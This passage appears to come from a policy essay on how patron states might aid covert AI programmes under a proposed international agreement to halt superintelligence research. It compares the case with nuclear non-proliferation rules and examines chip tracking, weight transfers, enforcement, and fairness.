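Help would also be more useful to a recipient during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower country that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader pauses, the follower has less and less to pick up as it closes the gap, so it catches up more slowly than the size of the lead suggests. A patron that deliberately shared its methods could replace some of what the follower no longer learned from the leader.

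An AI agreement could also create a motive that the nuclear patrons mostly lacked. France, China and the Soviet Union had no inspectors at home and could build whatever they wanted there. A member of an AI agreement could not, so it might move forbidden work to a state that had not signed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists this kind of secret offshoring among the ways outsiders could undermine its proposed agreement. A patron that did this would be helping itself as much as the recipient, and could blame the recipient if anyone found the project.

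Finally, some of the help, such as a copy of a model's weights, would cost the patron very little and be hard to trace.

### Why it might not

A state with enough chips and experts to help another could usually run the project itself. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that China could hide about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at home, and a government that could do this would gain little by sharing the secret with foreigners. Moving a project abroad makes sense mainly for a member of the agreement that expects inspectors to find it at home but not in another country.

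The patron would also lose control of what it gave. Pakistan's centrifuge technology ended up in Libya, Iran and North Korea, and a recipient could pass on a model far more easily. The recipient could also use the model against the patron, for example by hacking its computers.

The danger that led to the agreement would also threaten the patron. China could help Pakistan get a nuclear bomb because it had little reason to fear that Pakistan would use the bomb against China. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. A patron that believed its ally might build such an AI would have reason to fear for itself, because neither the alliance nor distance would make it safer.

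This is a strong argument against helping, but only for a government that believes superintelligence is possible and dangerous. Some governments might sign the agreement under American or Chinese pressure without believing this. Others might believe it but think their ally would stop well short of building superintelligence. A patron could also offer much more modest help, such as a model that is good at hacking, which would be useful in a conflict without seeming to put the patron at risk.

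So a patron is unlikely to knowingly back an ally's attempt at superintelligence. It might more plausibly give a programme limited help without asking about its final aim.

### Members, outsiders and protectors

A patron that had signed the agreement would violate it by helping a covert programme, and inspectors would already have access to its data centres. A patron outside the agreement could help without violating it, but on Finke's assumptions would have less to give. An outside state would be dangerous if it had many chips and had either refused to sign or withdrawn.

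Sheltering a programme requires much less of a government than actively helping it. A government can block an inspection, oppose sanctions or warn others not to attack without having any spare chips. A member could shelter an AI programme as the United States sheltered Pakistan's nuclear programme, and say that it was only asking for better evidence.

Whether a penalty would deter a patron depends on how likely the patron is to be caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patron values a successful programme at 100 units and thinks the programme has a 30 percent chance of success, so its expected gain is 30 units. If it would lose 50 units by being exposed, helping is worthwhile unless the chance of exposure is above 60 percent. If it would lose 150, any chance above 20 percent would deter it. Outsiders would be much less likely to notice a gift of weights than a shipment of chips,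 so deterring the gift would take a much heavier penalty.

Finke expects the penalty for cheating to be light. In the pessimistic case the paper assumes, great powers could not switch off one another's chips, and cheating would mainly damage the cheater's reputation.

### What the nuclear rules changed

Article I of the NPT bans a broad range of assistance, but it binds only the members that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office).

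Ten of the twelve recipients on Kroenig's list first got sensitive assistance from a government that was then outside the treaty. The Soviet Union helped China before the treaty existed, France and China did not join until 1992, and Pakistan never has. Italy and West Germany, which helped the other two recipients, were members, but Article I did not apply to them because they had no nuclear weapons.

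No government on the list, then, began its help in breach of the ban. The ban may have worked, or the governments that wanted to help may have stayed out of the treaty. It is hard to tell which, because the United States and the Soviet Union, which largely wrote the treaty, already had their own reasons not to spread the bomb. The ban also had another gap, because Article I binds only states with recognised nuclear weapons. North Korea was not one of them, so it had made no promise under Article I when it later began helping Syria, even though it was still a member of the treaty.

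The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons closes both gaps on paper. Its members may not help "anyone", including companies and individuals, do what the treaty forbids, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined, and the Monitor counted 40 states that assisted or encouraged prohibited activities in 2024. A wider ban is of limited use if the likely patrons don't sign it.

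India's 1974 nuclear test led the main exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on which goods need special care and what conditions to attach to them, which makes it harder for a buyer to play one supplier off against another. The group's most important step was probably its 1992 rule requiring safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities.

The group's rules are not legally binding, however, and members can agree to set them aside. They did so for India in 2008, although India had never joined the NPT. The rules also depend on each government controlling its own companies, but Khan's network got equipment from firms in several member countries. Export licensing is a weak defence against a patron, because the government issuing the licences is the one that wants to help.

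The third measure targeted recipients. After the 1991 war, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model "Additional Protocol", which states can add to their existing inspection agreements. It lets inspectors visit more places to look for undeclared material and, according to Scher and colleagues, interview the people who work there. States also have to report their exports of specialised nuclear equipment, so the agency can compare what one country says it sold with what another says it has.

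More than 140 states now have such a protocol in force, but accepting one is voluntary. Assad's Syria never did, and Libya accepted one only after giving up its weapons programme. Iran applied the protocol for about two years from late 2003 and again for about five years under its 2015 nuclear deal. Other governments can at least use a refusal to decide where to look, though many states have refused for reasons unrelated to a secret programme.

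### What an AI agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require every member to prevent work towards superintelligence on its own territory, and to either assist or "not impede" other members' reasonable efforts to stop it in non-member states. The second duty in effect bans members from sheltering outsiders, which the NPT does not do.

The draft also forbids members to fund, host, supervise or teach prohibited research, or to provide chips for it. Scher and colleagues wrote this rule to cover projects divided between countries. In their example, a company in one country hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping its part of the work.

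The rules on chips are the most detailed. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and update their registers every 90 days. Sales to outsiders would normally be refused. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so a patron could not write off 10,000 chips as scrap and ship them to an ally.

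The table applies the draft to the main kinds of help.

| Help | From a member | From an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Forbidden without approval, and likely to leave a gap in the registers | No promise broken, but members would stop selling it replacements |
| Remote access | Allowed, but inspectors monitor what the chips do | No inspection |
| Weights of an existing model | No specific rule | No rule |
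| Experts and training methods | Forbidden if they assist prohibited research | Members must still stop their own citizens and firms from taking part |
| Sheltering | Forbidden where it impedes action against an outsider, but the United States and China have vetoes | No promise broken |

Chips that a patron gave away before the agreement began would escape most of these rules. Members would have 120 days to declare their existing clusters, but the register would not show when chips missing from the start had been transferred. Investigators would have to identify the missing chips from old sales records.

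Other proposals pay less attention to outsiders. Koopmanschap and Barten recorded which measures appear in each of eight proposals and verification studies, including this draft.

| Measure | Number of the eight that include it | Help it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 | Chips taken from a declared site |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 | New chips diverted on the way to a buyer |
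| Export controls on AI chips | 3 | Open sales to outsiders |
| Detection of illegal chip trade | 2 | Smuggling |
| Financial intelligence | 2 | Purchases and payments, but not gifts |
| Monitoring of researchers' employment | 2 | Experts whom a patron sends or a recipient hires |
| Limits on outsiders' cloud access | 1 | Compute that a patron lends or rents |

Scher and colleagues' proposal is the only one in the last row, and they mention a complete ban on remote access only as a possible addition. They would rather let outsiders rent chips in member countries, as long as inspectors can see how the chips are used.

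Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain how that monitoring could work. They describe six separate ways to check how a large data centre is being used:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
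- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Together these methods could catch a member that lent a declared data centre to a foreign programme, because the checks concern what the chips are doing, not who owns the project. But the study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and the technical methods still need a lot of development. Whistleblowers and interviews are the closest to ready. They may also work best for detecting a patron's help, because a project shared between two governments has more people who might talk.

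Tracing people and money would help with the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, few enough for governments to notice if some moved abroad. MIRI suggests discouraging these experts from travelling to certain states. It also suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a covert programme to hire.

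### The gap around weights

Scher and colleagues' draft has no article on transferring the weights of existing models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the agreement concentrates on hardware because software is much harder to monitor. That focus is sensible for stopping new training, but it leaves out the transfer of weights, which is the help a patron could give most easily.

The draft would restrict what a recipient could do with the model. Members could not train an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations, and would have to report any further training above 10^22. They would also have to declare any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Kimi K3 would need about 35 H100s to hold a single copy, so a member that ran it in secret would break the cluster rule.

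This would be very difficult to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment. Further training would be even harder to detect if the model were small enough to train on 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, so they would reach the limit of 10^23 in about ten weeks.

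An earlier draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has a general obligation that covers transfer as well as development. Such a clause would at least make giving away model weights a clear violation. It might also make a government's own officials and engineers more willing to report it.

The United States has already tried to control weights by national law. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a framework of January 2025 that placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration dropped it that May. In June 2026 the government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later it exempted some trusted partners, and on 1 July it restored international access to the more widely used model. A government can evidently restrict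 a company's model quickly, but such a restriction would not stop the same government from giving the model to an ally.

Better security at AI companies has a similar limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions that frontier models can be terabytes in size, which may make unauthorised copying easier to notice. But if the patron's government has authorised the copy, the company's alarms don't help anyone else. Scher recommends preventing the spread of models that can do AI research, but doubts that companies could keep them from a well-resourced state, even if the owner gave that state no help.

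### Who would punish the patron?

In Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council judges violations and can order extra monitoring, make a member give up AI hardware, and call for sanctions. A member that shipped chips to a covert programme could face all of these, although the draft has no separate penalty for patrons.

The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Either could therefore block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of an ally, which also needs the council's consensus. This would give the two most likely protectors a legal way to shelter another state's programme, even though the same draft bars them from impeding action against outsiders.

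Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting members act alone. A member with credible evidence could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage a project or attack its hardware. The other members would promise not to retaliate if the action is necessary and proportionate. An attack on a small recipient is conceivable, since Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. A military attack on a patron with nuclear weapons is much harder to imagine, so the recipient would face most of the threat.

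A patron could also leave the agreement, but it would first have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. North Korea's departure from the NPT suggests that a determined government might not wait to finish the procedure. Finke recommends only four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members can respond if an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. A patron's gift of chips could cause this emergency, and it might lead other members to withdraw as well.

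### Feasibility, intrusion and fairness

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. There are also technical reasons to doubt it would work. Border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, but chips give off no such signal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features inside chips might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the machines.

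An agreement may also become harder to sustain over time. In Gan's model, two countries can keep cooperating as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither of them more than it gains from the deal. As the world's compute grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. Gan calculates that cooperation could last until month 25.5 if both countries did matching safety research and could verify it, and until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. The exact months depend on the model's assumptions, but a patron's chips would presumably shorten the response time further.

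Supporters can answer that an agreement need not catch everything. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If so, a recipient would have far fewer new ideas to borrow, and its patron would have fewer to offer. But small experiments would still be nearly impossible to police. Scher cites a finding that researchers had developed about half the innovations in two well-known models with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips.

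The measures that would work best against patrons are among the most intrusive. Scher considers search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' work devices, and warns that governments could use them for political repression. Baker and colleagues add that inspections could leak sensitive information and concentrate power, so they would limit monitoring to large projects. This limit would protect ordinary researchers but also exempt a recipient that only runs a donated model on a few dozen chips.

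States without chips have a different complaint. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the United States and China would control the inspections and could amend the terms for everyone else. States that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips. The draft is fairer in one respect than the NPT, which let five countries keep their bombs, because its training limits would bind the United States and China too. But both would start with better models and far more chips than anyone else, and the limits would help them keep that lead.

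A state that feels shut out has a reason to look for a patron. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes linking the management of AI risks to fairer access and technical help. MIRI similarly proposes supervised use of members' data centres, technical assistance for poorer countries, and having richer members pay more of the monitoring costs.

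The NPT made a comparable offer of peaceful nuclear technology, and most states accepted it. Supervised compute would be safer to share than a research reactor, because the hosts could keep the machines and watch what ran on them. But that control also makes the offer less attractive, because a government that depended on American or Chinese data centres could lose access in a day, and might therefore want a secret supply of its own.
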